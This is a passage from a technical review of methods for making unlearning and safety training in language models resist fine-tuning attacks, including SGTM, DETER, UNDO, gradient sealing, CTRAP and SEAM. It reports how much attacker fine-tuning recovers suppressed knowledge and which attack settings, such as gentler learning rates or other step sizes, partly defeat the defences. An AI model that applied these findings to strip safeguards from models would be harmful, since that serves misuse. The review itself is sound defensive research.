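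Deliberately damaging a model with random noise may still be useful. An earlier post by Sondej, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, compared good unlearning to precise surgery and described a method that combined selectivity with meta-learning, in which the developer trains the model against simulated attacks. In a comment, Fabien Roger objected to the meta-learning because such methods tend to be weak against attacks they did not train for. Roger expected scrubbing the weights with random noise, as UNDO does, to be more promising for high-stakes uses where developers don't know what attack to expect. The critics' argument applies to damage that a developer leaves for an attacker to repair, whereas UNDO repairs its damage before release.

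### Training knowledge into weights that can be deleted

The methods so far look for separable knowledge in a finished model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), which makes the knowledge separable during pretraining. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target domain. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the target, the reserved part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units.

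When the model trains on text labelled as biology, SGTM discards the gradients for all but the reserved weights, so only those weights learn from it. On a sample of the remaining text, it switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The rest of the text trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

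Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on equal parts of biology and other text, until it predicted biology as well as a model that had trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
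| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The paper's headline figure is that recovery takes seven times as long after SGTM as after RMU, which is easy to reverse. SGTM was about as durable as data filtering. Still, the attacker needed 92 million tokens, equal to about two thirds of the biology text in the original training data, and so had to teach the model most of the subject again.

Comparing the two filters is also a small test of whether broader removal is harder to undo. Removing three neighbouring fields in addition to biology delayed recovery by only 8 percent. Shilov and colleagues measure the damage to those fields as the share of training computation a normal model could do without and still perform as well. The damage was 7 percent for the narrow filter, 67 percent for the broad one and 38 percent for SGTM, which also lost about 5 percent on general knowledge. The narrow filter therefore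 resisted recovery nearly as well as the broad one while harming the neighbouring fields much less.

SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from under a million tokens, because the unlabelled text had mostly trained the reserved weights. This weakens the practical argument that developers must discard too much data because their classifiers will miss something.

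These results come from very small models, and the targets were ordinary biology and Spanish. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a related method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, with removable modules for subjects including virology and cybersecurity. The method resisted a short fine-tuning attack about as well as data filtering did. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to models built from many specialised subnetworks, moving hazardous knowledge into a few that the developer can remove. But precise control over weights doesn't guarantee that the subject removed is narrow, and deleting a virology module also takes ordinary virology away from vaccine researchers.

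### Less entanglement, less damage

If damage to shared structure is the problem, a model in which the target capability shares less structure with other capabilities should be easier to unlearn cleanly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) supports this with a controlled experiment on six models. Damage to the retained domain was about 4 times lower in the most disentangled model under two unlearning methods and 1.3 times lower under the third. The researchers used SGTM only to vary the entanglement, and left the reserved weights in place when they applied the unlearning methods.

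The factor of 1.3 is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. RMU was one of the two methods with a fourfold difference, but it did very little damage to any of the models. On subjects close to biology, RMU showed no clear pattern, while the other method kept its fourfold difference. The researchers acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other things about the models besides their entanglement.

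They did not measure recovery, so their results don't show whether entanglement makes unlearning more or less resistant to tampering. Unlearning might erase biology knowledge more completely when few weights contain it. Or it might only disconnect those weights from the rest of the model, which would do little damage but could easily be reversed by an attacker. Fine-tuning the same six models after unlearning and counting the steps until the biology knowledge returned would help settle this.

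### Skills without a separable core

A defender of broad removal can reply that the evidence for precise removal comes mostly from tests on facts, which are the easiest things to separate. Deeb and Roger left skill-testing questions out of their version of WMDP. They note that their method does not cover skills such as coding, because it is hard to divide a skill into two sets of questions where learning one helps little with the other. Sondej and Yang started from the same selection and kept only questions with short answers. They acknowledge that CIR's central assumption, that common directions are irrelevant, suits rare facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may involve directions common to many texts. RepSelect also worked less well on a tendency than on hazardous knowledge. It cut the probability of hazardous biology answers after an attack by about three quarters, but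 the probability of abusive answers about animals by only 13 percent.

Cybersecurity is the hardest case. Roland and colleagues note that the same knowledge can help someone defend or attack a computer system. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to follow what the code does and identify where it goes wrong, whether the user plans to fix the flaw or exploit it. There may be nothing specific to attacks that a precise method could remove. CIR would probably treat most of the skill as common structure and not remove it.

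In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, suppression with MLP Breaking and CIR was less durable for cybersecurity than for biology. Accuracy after the attack was 37.2 percent for cybersecurity and 29.7 percent for biology. The questions may explain part of the difference. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions, and accuracy rose after the attack on 21 of them. The longest option was correct in about half of those 21, but in only one of the other seven.

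Precise removal does have this limit, but it doesn't follow that broad removal would last. If finding flaws depends on a general understanding of code, a developer would have to damage that understanding to suppress the ability, and an attacker could repair the damage with any collection of ordinary programs. Roland and colleagues propose giving trusted users a version with the cybersecurity module and everyone else a version without it. This avoids having to separate attack from defence, but defenders outside the trusted group get no help, and the protection fails once someone leaks the module.

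## How much resistance a given amount of damage buys

Some damaging methods make a capability harder to recover and others don't, so it is more useful to compare them by how much extra fine-tuning an attacker needs for each bit of usefulness the developer gives up. A little damage may be worth accepting if it forces the attacker to do much more fine-tuning, but if it doesn't, the developer should look for a better method before debating whether the damage is tolerable.

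To calculate resistance per unit of damage, researchers have to measure both on the same models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* for several kinds of suppression, using models they trained from scratch.

### Pushing a model away from medicine as it learns

Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous domain, with biology as the adjacent domain. They trained models with between 113 million and 1,030 million parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They scored every document for medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-scoring documents until a fifth of the text was gone. In a test sample, this cut removed 99 percent of the medical documents, but it was already broad, since only 45 percent of what it removed was medical.

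DETER puts some of the removed text to use. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, it takes one step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Leaving out the optimizer's rescaling, the two kinds of step are

$$\text{ordinary: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{filtered}}(\theta), \qquad \text{suppression: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

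where $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c$ sets the strength of suppression (3 for the largest model, 5 for the others). The suppression steps use only the highest-scoring documents, about 94 percent of which are medical, because any biology text among them would train the model against biology. The extra steps add about 2 percent to the cost of pretraining.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from the PubMed database. They counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, using the learning rate that reached that level fastest. They compared DETER with document filtering alone, with token filtering (which hides medical words inside documents) and with RMU applied to the finished filtered model. They gave RMU as much medical text as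 DETER and chose the most resistant RMU version from those that retained broadly similar performance.

The table gives the results for the largest models. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and higher numbers mean worse predictions. General loss is measured on ordinary web text, and the task losses are measured on the correct answers to test questions.

| Method | General loss | General task loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | PubMed tokens to recover |
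|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

A rise of 0.59 in biology task loss means that the probability the model gives each token of a correct answer is divided by about 1.8. The factor for RMU is 3.1. RMU also did more damage to general text and the same damage on general questions, yet an attacker could undo it with about a fourteenth as many tokens. Before the attack, RMU seemed to suppress medicine more strongly than DETER, so a developer who tested only the released model might well have picked RMU.

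Since RMU and DETER both build on the filter, filtering alone is a natural baseline for the exchange rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{tokens to recover} - \text{tokens to recover after filtering alone}}{\text{biology task loss} - \text{biology task loss after filtering alone}}$$

This gives about 0.07 million tokens per unit of biology loss for RMU and about 13 million for DETER. The figure for DETER is rough because it comes from dividing by a difference of only 0.15, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once. But if the true difference were 0.25, the figure would still be about 8 million. DETER's advantage was smaller in smaller models. At 113 million parameters, it did about as much damage to biology as RMU and took a little over twice as many tokens to undo.

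Most of DETER's damage to biology comes from the filter, which on its own delays the attacker very little. In the smallest model, suppression worked without filtering, but combining the two gave much more resistance for the same general loss, which is a reason to keep the filter.

### Where extra damage stops helping

Glarou and Jaggi also varied the strength of suppression in the three smaller models. At first, stronger suppression made recovery take longer while raising general loss only a little. Beyond a certain point, it raised general loss a lot and added hardly any resistance. Larger models reached a higher level of resistance before the gains leveled off. A developer using DETER would therefore want to stop near the point where the gains level off.

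The timing of suppression also matters. A separate comparison delayed the first suppression step while keeping the total number of suppression steps the same and general loss approximately matched. Recovery is given as a multiple of the tokens needed after filtering alone.

| Model size | Suppression starts after | Biology task loss | Tokens to recover, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% of pretraining | +1.01 | 3.05× |
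| 113 million | 20% | +0.90 | 3.01× |
| 113 million | 60% | +1.18 | 3.67× |
| 224 million | 0% | +0.73 | 4.07× |
| 224 million | 20% | +0.72 | 6.11× |
| 224 million | 60% | +0.96 | 6.78× |
| 521 million | 0% | +0.70 | 13.53× |
| 521 million | 60% | +1.02 | 16.01× |

Starting late did more damage to biology and made recovery slower at every model size, but the resistance gained for a given amount of damage varied a great deal. In the 224-million-parameter model, moving the start from 0 to 20 percent of pretraining made recovery take 50 percent longer with no extra damage to biology. Moving it from 20 to 60 percent added only another 11 percent and did noticeable damage.

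In another experiment, a technical choice greatly increased the damage without adding resistance. Optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, track running averages of past gradients and use them to set the size and direction of each update. DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary steps and suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used shared averages in the smallest model, the increase in loss on biology abstracts grew from 0.57 to 25.60, while resistance to recovery fell slightly, from 1.66 to 1.62 times that of filtering. An increase of 25.6 makes the correct next token, on average, more than a hundred billion times less likely. The model had practically lost the ability to predict biology text, but its general loss changed by only 0.01. Two further comparisons with a different optimizer showed the same pattern.

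Glarou and Jaggi compared suppressing whole medical documents with suppressing only the medical words in them, and found some support for tolerating imprecision. They measured spillover as the increase in loss on biology abstracts divided by the increase on PubMed text. In the smallest model, suppressing whole documents gave a spillover of 1.11 and made recovery take 3.05 times as long as filtering did. The more selective of two word-level versions gave a spillover of 1.04 and made recovery take 2.43 times as long as filtering, with the same general loss. Suppressing whole documents therefore made recovery take about a quarter longer than this word-level version did, with about 7 percent more spillover.

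This is the study's clearest evidence that a developer can be too precise, but it is weak. The other word-level version had a spillover of 1.12 and a recovery figure of 2.94, close to the results of suppressing whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi think mistakes in labelling individual words may explain part of the gap. If so, a better labeller could make suppression both precise and hard to reverse. Even the most precise version raised loss on biology slightly more than it raised loss on medicine, so none of these small models shows what truly precise suppression would achieve.

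### How much resistance 2.09 million tokens represents

In absolute terms, DETER is easy to undo. The attack uses 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010 percent of the number used to pretrain the largest model. That is about 51 steps at the attack's batch size, compared with two or three for filtering alone. The developer uses around 200 times as much computation on the suppression steps as the attacker uses to reverse them.

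The trend across model sizes also looks less impressive when recovery is measured as a share of pretraining. DETER's advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But the number of tokens needed for recovery grew about fivefold while the pretraining data grew ninefold, so recovery took a smaller share of pretraining in the largest model than in the smallest.

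O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning after filtering alone, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered almost immediately. Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery was defined. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once its PubMed loss matched that of an unfiltered model that had never been fine-tuned on PubMed. At the largest size, the filtered model's loss started only 0.21 above that threshold, and the model could have closed that gap partly by learning how biomedical papers are written.

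The test questions support this reading. When the 521-million-parameter models reached the PubMed target, the filtered model's medical task loss was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, and the DETER model's was 2.32 above it. An attacker who stopped there would have a model that predicts medical prose well but answers medical questions badly. The attack had also made the DETER model worse at general tasks, raising its loss on them from 0.28 to 0.71 above the unfiltered model's.

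That suggests the token counts understate the work an attacker would have to do. But DETER's advantage over token filtering may be temporary. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to about 16 million tokens. Throughout the attack, the DETER model did worse on medical questions than the model with plain filtering, as a defender would want, but by the end DETER was no harder to undo than token filtering.

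Medicine is also an awkward substitute for weapons-relevant knowledge. It is a large subject with plenty of public text, while a dangerous topic may be narrow and have data that is hard to find. Glarou and Jaggi also defined medicine to include virology and immunology, so the biology score leaves out most of what a vaccine researcher needs, and losing that knowledge counts as a success in the exchange rate. A developer who wanted to suppress only the dangerous part of virology would have to measure damage to knowledge much closer to the target, where the damage would probably be worse.

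### Paying with computation instead

UNDO, a method from Lee and colleagues, damages a copy of an unlearned model and then repairs it, which avoids much of the loss in usefulness but takes more computation. The repair is a form of distillation, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. The teacher's outputs no longer show the unwanted capability, so distillation restores the copy's general ability without giving it examples of what the developer wants gone. Any unwanted capability left in the copy is what the damage failed to remove.

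Lee and colleagues placed the resulting models on a scale between ordinary unlearning and training from scratch on perfectly filtered data:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $P$ is performance on the suppressed task after an attack, so $R$ is 0 for a model no more resistant than the teacher and 1 for one as resistant as the filtered model. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for repair, and a damage setting ($\alpha$) of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably. For multiplication and division, the gain wasn't meaningful until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, while filtering requires classifying every document.

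The 20 to 40 percent saving in computation at the strongest setting may be an overestimate, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. Glarou and Jaggi estimate that running a second model of the same size adds about a third to the computation in a step. UNDO would then need between 80 and 107 percent of the computation of training from scratch, unless the developer stored the teacher's outputs or was going to distil the model anyway. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and for them unlearning beforehand would add little computation.

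When UNDO includes much less repair, it also makes the model less useful. In the WMDP test, it lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5 percent. Lee and colleagues ran that test on an existing two-billion-parameter model, reducing every weight by a quarter and adding no noise. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and lost ability. UNDO's clear advantage in the experiments with Korean and arithmetic has therefore not carried over to hazardous knowledge, possibly because too little computation was used.

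Sondej and colleagues say that distilling into a fresh model takes about as much compute as pretraining, and they consider it a different class of solution. Their own method, RepSelect, takes 5 to 20 minutes per run. They compared it with five others at the same level of damage, stopping each method when the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a fixed amount. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the probability of unwanted answers after an attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did, while MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. A developer without the compute to repair a model may therefore still get much more resistance for the same damage by choosing more carefully what to change.

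### Resistance at a fixed level of usefulness

Another method tries to make the model itself harder to train on the target domain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from the same fact as the theorem of Rosati and colleagues, that two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. (They are a different group from the one that built WMDP.) In their toy example, a model's output on the dangerous task is $w \times u$. The developer sets $w$ to 0, so the output is 0 whatever $u$ is. An attacker who then takes one training step of size $\eta$ towards an output of 1 gets

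$$w = \eta u, \qquad \text{output} = \eta u^2$$

If the developer has also reduced $u$ from 1 to 0.1, the attacker gains a hundredth as much. The model's harmless outputs stay the same, so in this example the extra resistance does not make the model less useful. But the attacker could undo the reduction by multiplying $u$ by 10 before training, which would not change the outputs either.

In a real model, gradient sealing works on the gates inside each layer, which control how strongly a unit responds. The training signal passing through a gate is multiplied by the slope of the gate's response, which is close to zero when the gate's input is strongly negative. The method first trains a disposable copy on target text and records which gates open further. It then pushes the inputs of those gates down in the original model, while suppressing dangerous answers and training on ordinary data to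 keep the model useful.

Li and colleagues do not report a trade-off comparable to the one in the DETER study. For their main tests, they adjusted every method until the released model kept at least 95 percent of its original usefulness, and they did not report usefulness at release. This is a sensible way to rank defences under a limit on damage, but it can't show whether losing another 5 percent of usefulness would have added any resistance.

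The advantage over RMU on hazardous knowledge was also tiny. After 125 steps of an attack on Zephyr-7B, the sealed model scored 34.1 percent on WMDP biology, the RMU model 34.8 percent and the undefended model 65.4 percent. In other tests, attacks have undone RMU within dozens of steps, so this attack, which used a single low learning rate, was probably too weak to show a difference between the methods. In a test with facts about invented authors, sealing did not protect the largest model when the attacker trained on different questions from those the defender had used. By the fifth round of training, the extraction score, which measures how much of each answer the model can complete, was 92.9 percent with sealing and 90.9 percent without any defence.

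In another experiment, they removed the part of the method that preserves ordinary abilities. The extraction score was still below 1 percent after ten rounds of attack, but the model's usefulness had fallen to zero.

### Why damage during pretraining may last longer

DETER seems to conflict with Sondej and Yang's finding that unlearning is usually reversible once it has raised loss on retained text by 0.1 percent. At the largest model size, DETER's general loss was 0.03 higher than that of filtering alone, or about 1 percent, since models this small typically have a total loss of around 3. If the 0.1 percent rule held generally, most of the suppression should have been easy to undo, but it resisted reversal much longer than filtering or RMU did.

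The stage of training is probably part of the explanation. Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent after pretraining, using the same medical documents and a penalty for changing the model's original predictions on other text. In the 521-million-parameter model, this raised general loss by 0.05, and recovery took at most 1.06 times as long as it did after filtering. With DETER, general loss rose by 0.04 and recovery took 13.5 times as long as after filtering. The objective and the documents were the same, so the extra resistance must come from mixing suppression with pretraining.

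Neither group has tested why this helps, but one inference would reconcile their results. When unlearning after pretraining damages structures the model needs for ordinary text, the attacker's fine-tuning may be the first training to repair them thoroughly, restoring the dangerous capability along with them. DETER follows each suppression step with 50 steps of ordinary training, and repeats this more than a thousand times in the largest model, so most of the damage that ordinary text can repair is gone before release. The remaining damage would be the kind that ordinary training does little to reverse, which Sondej and Yang also aim for by making their changes more selective.

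The experiment with shared optimizer averages fits this account. Sharing the averages did enormous damage to biology and medicine, but nearly all the additional medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. The model with shared averages also started much further from the target than its counterpart and recovered slightly faster, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that DETER models take longer to recover only because they start further away.

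The two groups also ran different tests, and a method could do well on one and badly on the other. Sondej and Yang trained on some facts and tested others, to see whether hidden knowledge would return. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker text from the target domain and measured how quickly the model learned to predict it. Fine-tuning a DETER model on ordinary web text, or on medical facts unrelated to the test questions, would show whether its medical knowledge is gone or only hidden. If the knowledge came back, DETER's high resistance for the damage it causes would hold only against attackers who train on medical papers.

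## Models designed to lose general ability when retrained for harm

Unlearning, filtering and DETER all damage the model before release, so the loss affects everyone who uses it. Conditional degradation is meant to confine the loss to attackers by making general ability fail only when someone retrains the model for harm. If this worked, a developer could heavily penalize misuse without making the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

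### Blocking a single task

The idea goes back to Henderson and colleagues, who called their version task blocking. They wanted an attacker to gain so little from the pretrained model that starting from random weights would be just as good. For an attacker with $n$ training examples, they measure the gain as

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

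where $\theta$ is the pretrained weights, $\theta^r$ is random weights, $D_n$ is the attacker's data, $f$ ranges over the ways of fine-tuning that the attacker can afford to try, and $M$ is performance on the harmful task afterwards. Blocking succeeds completely if the gain is zero or negative.

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains the model against a simulated attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps and records the harmful loss after each one. It then updates the original model to raise those losses while lowering the loss on a task the developer wants to keep:

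$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \Big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{desired}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k) \Big)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the copy's weights after $k$ steps. On a task with two possible answers, a model could reach a very high loss by getting everything wrong, and an attacker would only have to reverse its answers. MLAC prevents this by measuring the loss after the simulated attacker has readjusted the copy's outputs.

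Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The harmful task was identifying the subject's gender, and the desired task was identifying the profession. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because a model with random weights could otherwise learn the harmful task from ten examples. After MLAC, fine-tuning BERT-tiny to identify gender worked about as badly as fine-tuning a random model, however much data the attacker had. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method that only removes information from the model in its current state had no visible effect.

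MLAC makes only one task hard to learn. It does not make general ability collapse, although Henderson and colleagues called these models self-destructing. They trained the model on the profession task throughout and left open whether it could still learn other harmless tasks. TAR applies much the same idea to large language models, and small changes to the attack defeated it.

### A model one step from collapse

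Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that a developer has to threaten a model's general ability because selectively removing harmful knowledge cannot work. They applied two unlearning methods to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 500 harmful examples. These models gave fewer harmful answers at first, but after about 400 steps they were as harmful as a model with no defence. Yi and colleagues conclude that a model with broad knowledge and the ability to learn quickly can pick up a harmful task without the removed knowledge.

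The experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the models may have retained the knowledge they seemed to relearn after unlearning. Deeb and Roger found that unlearned facts returned even when the attacker's data didn't contain them, so the models couldn't have quickly learned those facts from the data. Lee and colleagues' English-only model was generally competent in language but still learned Korean slowly. Yi and colleagues therefore probably overstate the role of general ability, though a trap that destroys it could still stop an attacker.

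CTRAP, short for collapse trap, sets the trap during safety training by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{alignment}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}});\, D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on helpful answers and refusals. In the second, $\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}})$ is where the weights would be after an attacker took one step of size $\alpha$ on harmful data. CTRAP evaluates the model at those hypothetical weights, $\theta'$, on general dialogue:

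$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}(\theta'; D) = \text{average over tokens in } D \text{ of } -\ln p(e \mid \text{preceding text};\, \theta')$$

Here $e$ is the fixed token "error". This loss is low when the model predicts "error" regardless of the preceding text. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the trap counts relative to ordinary training. Minimising the sum therefore favours weights that behave well as they are, but that one harmful training step would turn into a model that can only repeat a single word. In an example from the paper, a model retrained for harm began an answer with "There are no" and then repeated "error" hundreds of times.

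Yi and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, with and without defences, on 100 to 500 harmful examples. On average, 39.4 percent of the undefended model's answers were then harmful, compared with 32.0 percent for the best rival defence and 5.2 percent for CTRAP. But CTRAP's protection weakened in the upper half of that range, with its rate of harmful answers rising from 2.5 percent at 300 examples to 11.3 percent at 500.

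CTRAP also depends on simulating a step of the right size. In a separate test with 100 examples, 2.2 percent of answers were harmful when the simulated step size, $\alpha$, was 0.1, compared with 12.2 percent when it was 0.01 and 10.5 percent when it was 1. Yi and colleagues assumed that a company fine-tunes the model for its customers and controls how the training runs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose any step size and train for as long as they like.

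### Making harmful and general training pull apart

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that links harmful retraining to a collapse in general ability without simulating an attack. SEAM compares two gradients at the model's current weights, one for the loss on harmful examples and one for the loss on general examples. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. SEAM minimises the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

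For small steps, the effect of harmful training on general loss is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{general}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{harmful}} \cdot g_{\text{general}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take a model with two weights, a harmful gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a step size of 0.01. One step of harmful training changes the weights by $(-0.03, -0.04)$. The harmful loss changes by about $3 \times (-0.03) + 4 \times (-0.04) = -0.25$, so the attacker makes progress. If the general gradient is $(-3, -4)$, the same step raises general loss by about 0.25, so the model gets worse at everything else as fast as it gets better at the harmful task. If the general gradient is $(4, -3)$, the changes cancel out, since $4 \times (-0.03) + (-3) \times (-0.04) = 0$, and the attacker pays nothing.

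The formula is a first-order approximation that treats both gradients as constant, which is reasonable only while the weights stay close to their released values. Each training step changes the gradients a little. Suppose that after 50 steps the general gradient has turned from $(-3, -4)$ to $(4, -3)$ while the harmful gradient is still $(3, 4)$. At that point, harmful training stops damaging the model, and if the general gradient keeps turning, the same training could begin to repair it. SEAM opposes the gradients at the weights it passes through before release, but nothing guarantees that they stay opposed at the weights an attacker's training passes through.

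Wang and colleagues do try to make that route longer with a second term in SEAM's loss, which raises the loss on harmful answers so that an attacker has to train for longer and damages the model more in the process. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the second term from ruining the model before release. When Wang and colleagues left out the term that opposes the gradients, attacks no longer reduced general ability much, so that term causes the collapse.

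The table gives average scores on four general benchmarks, in percent. The attack fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful examples at the highest of five learning rates.

| Model | Original | Original after attack | With SEAM | With SEAM after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 22.9 |
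| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 26.0 |

A score of about 25 is close to guessing, and the collapsed models produced strings of disconnected short words. Attackers can avoid the collapse by training more gently, but the model stayed safe in most of these milder attacks. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score passes 10 percent while its average benchmark score stays above 30. They report that no attack compromised Llama-2-7B in their main tests.

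Some of their other results do meet that definition. At one intermediate learning rate, Llama-3.2-3B reached a harmfulness score of 17.5 percent and still scored 40.4 on the benchmarks. At another, Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 percent and scored 35.5 on the benchmarks. These failures are mild, since the undefended models reached about 78 percent, but they suggest that attacks in a middle range of strength can make a model somewhat harmful while leaving it some general ability.

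*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is simpler than SEAM and changes only the training data. It fine-tunes models on about 8,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a fluent answer to some other question. If asked how to bully a child, for instance, the model might talk about J. K. Rowling. Harmful retraining has to make these answers less likely to replace them. Chen and colleagues expect this to damage the model's general ability to write good text, because the answers are themselves good general text.

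With SDD, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 47.0 percent on MMLU before harmful retraining and 29.3 percent after. Its score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 33.0 to 13.8 percent. However, Chen and colleagues do not give either score for an unprotected model after the same retraining, so it isn't clear how much of the drop SDD caused. Their theorem proves that harmful retraining lowers general accuracy under some settings of a simplified model, but it doesn't prove that SDD produces those settings.

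### What honest users lose

On the models their developers mainly tested, these methods did little to reduce performance for ordinary users. SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average benchmark score from 51.6 to 50.8. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 17.3 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the original. That gap is small enough to be chance. On three other fine-tuning tasks, the SEAM model did about as well as the original or better. SDD slightly raised MMLU scores at release, and the model reached 49.1 percent after fine-tuning on harmless conversations. With CTRAP, accuracy after harmless fine-tuning was within one point of the undefended average on all three tasks tested.

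The first two rows of the table are the most favourable for SEAM. On Llama-3.1-8B, SEAM lowered the score by 6.3 points before anyone attacked the model, which is about a sixth of the model's margin above guessing. Every user would have this weaker model, even if nobody ever tried to misuse it. A developer who chooses SEAM for the damage it does when a model is retrained for harm would therefore have to check how much damage it does before any retraining, on the particular model they plan to release.

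People who fine-tune a model for legitimate work that resembles harm risk triggering the trap, because it responds to the direction in which training moves the weights, whatever the person's intentions. In the two-weight example, suppose a fifth of someone's data has the harmful gradient $(3, 4)$ and the rest has the opposite gradient, $(-3, -4)$, for general ability. The combined gradient is $(-1.8, -2.4)$, and a step of 0.01 lowers general loss by about 0.15 while raising harmful loss by the same amount. So a little harmful-looking data should do no damage as long as harmless data outweighs it.

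Wang and colleagues' measurements fit this. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training data, the SEAM model's benchmark average was 50.8, almost exactly the same as before. Its harmfulness score rose to only 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model. Their figures show hardly any loss of general ability, although they describe it as falling as the share of harmful data rises.

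They also fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, with answers from another language model. The model kept its general ability and wrongly refused 8 percent of safe prompts, down from 16 percent. It still refused 98 percent of unsafe prompts, while the undefended model's rate fell from 100 to 90 percent after the same training. Opposed gradients could explain that difference, because they make training on harmless text also push the model away from harmful answers.

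This is good evidence that alarming vocabulary alone doesn't set off the trap. It is weaker evidence about vaccine researchers, whose papers may contain some of the knowledge an attacker wants. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues built the trap from seven categories of harmful content and attacked the model with seven others. The strongest attack still reduced its benchmark average to 26.6. Developers need this kind of generalisation because they can't list every harm in advance. But a trap that catches harmful topics it wasn't built from might also catch legitimate topics close to the target. None of these studies fine-tuned a protected model on papers from the adjacent domain and measured the effect on its general ability.

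Sometimes the same task has both harmful and legitimate uses. Henderson and colleagues blocked gender identification because a government could use such tools to pick out members of a persecuted group. Someone checking whether hiring software treats women and men alike might need the same tool, and MLAC would block it for them too.

If honest users set off a trap by mistake, they lose a training run and can go back to the original weights. Attackers can also go back, losing only the computation they spent on the collapsed copy, and try again with different settings. Conditional degradation therefore deters attackers only if nearly every attempt they have the resources to make ends in collapse.

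### What happens when the attacker keeps training

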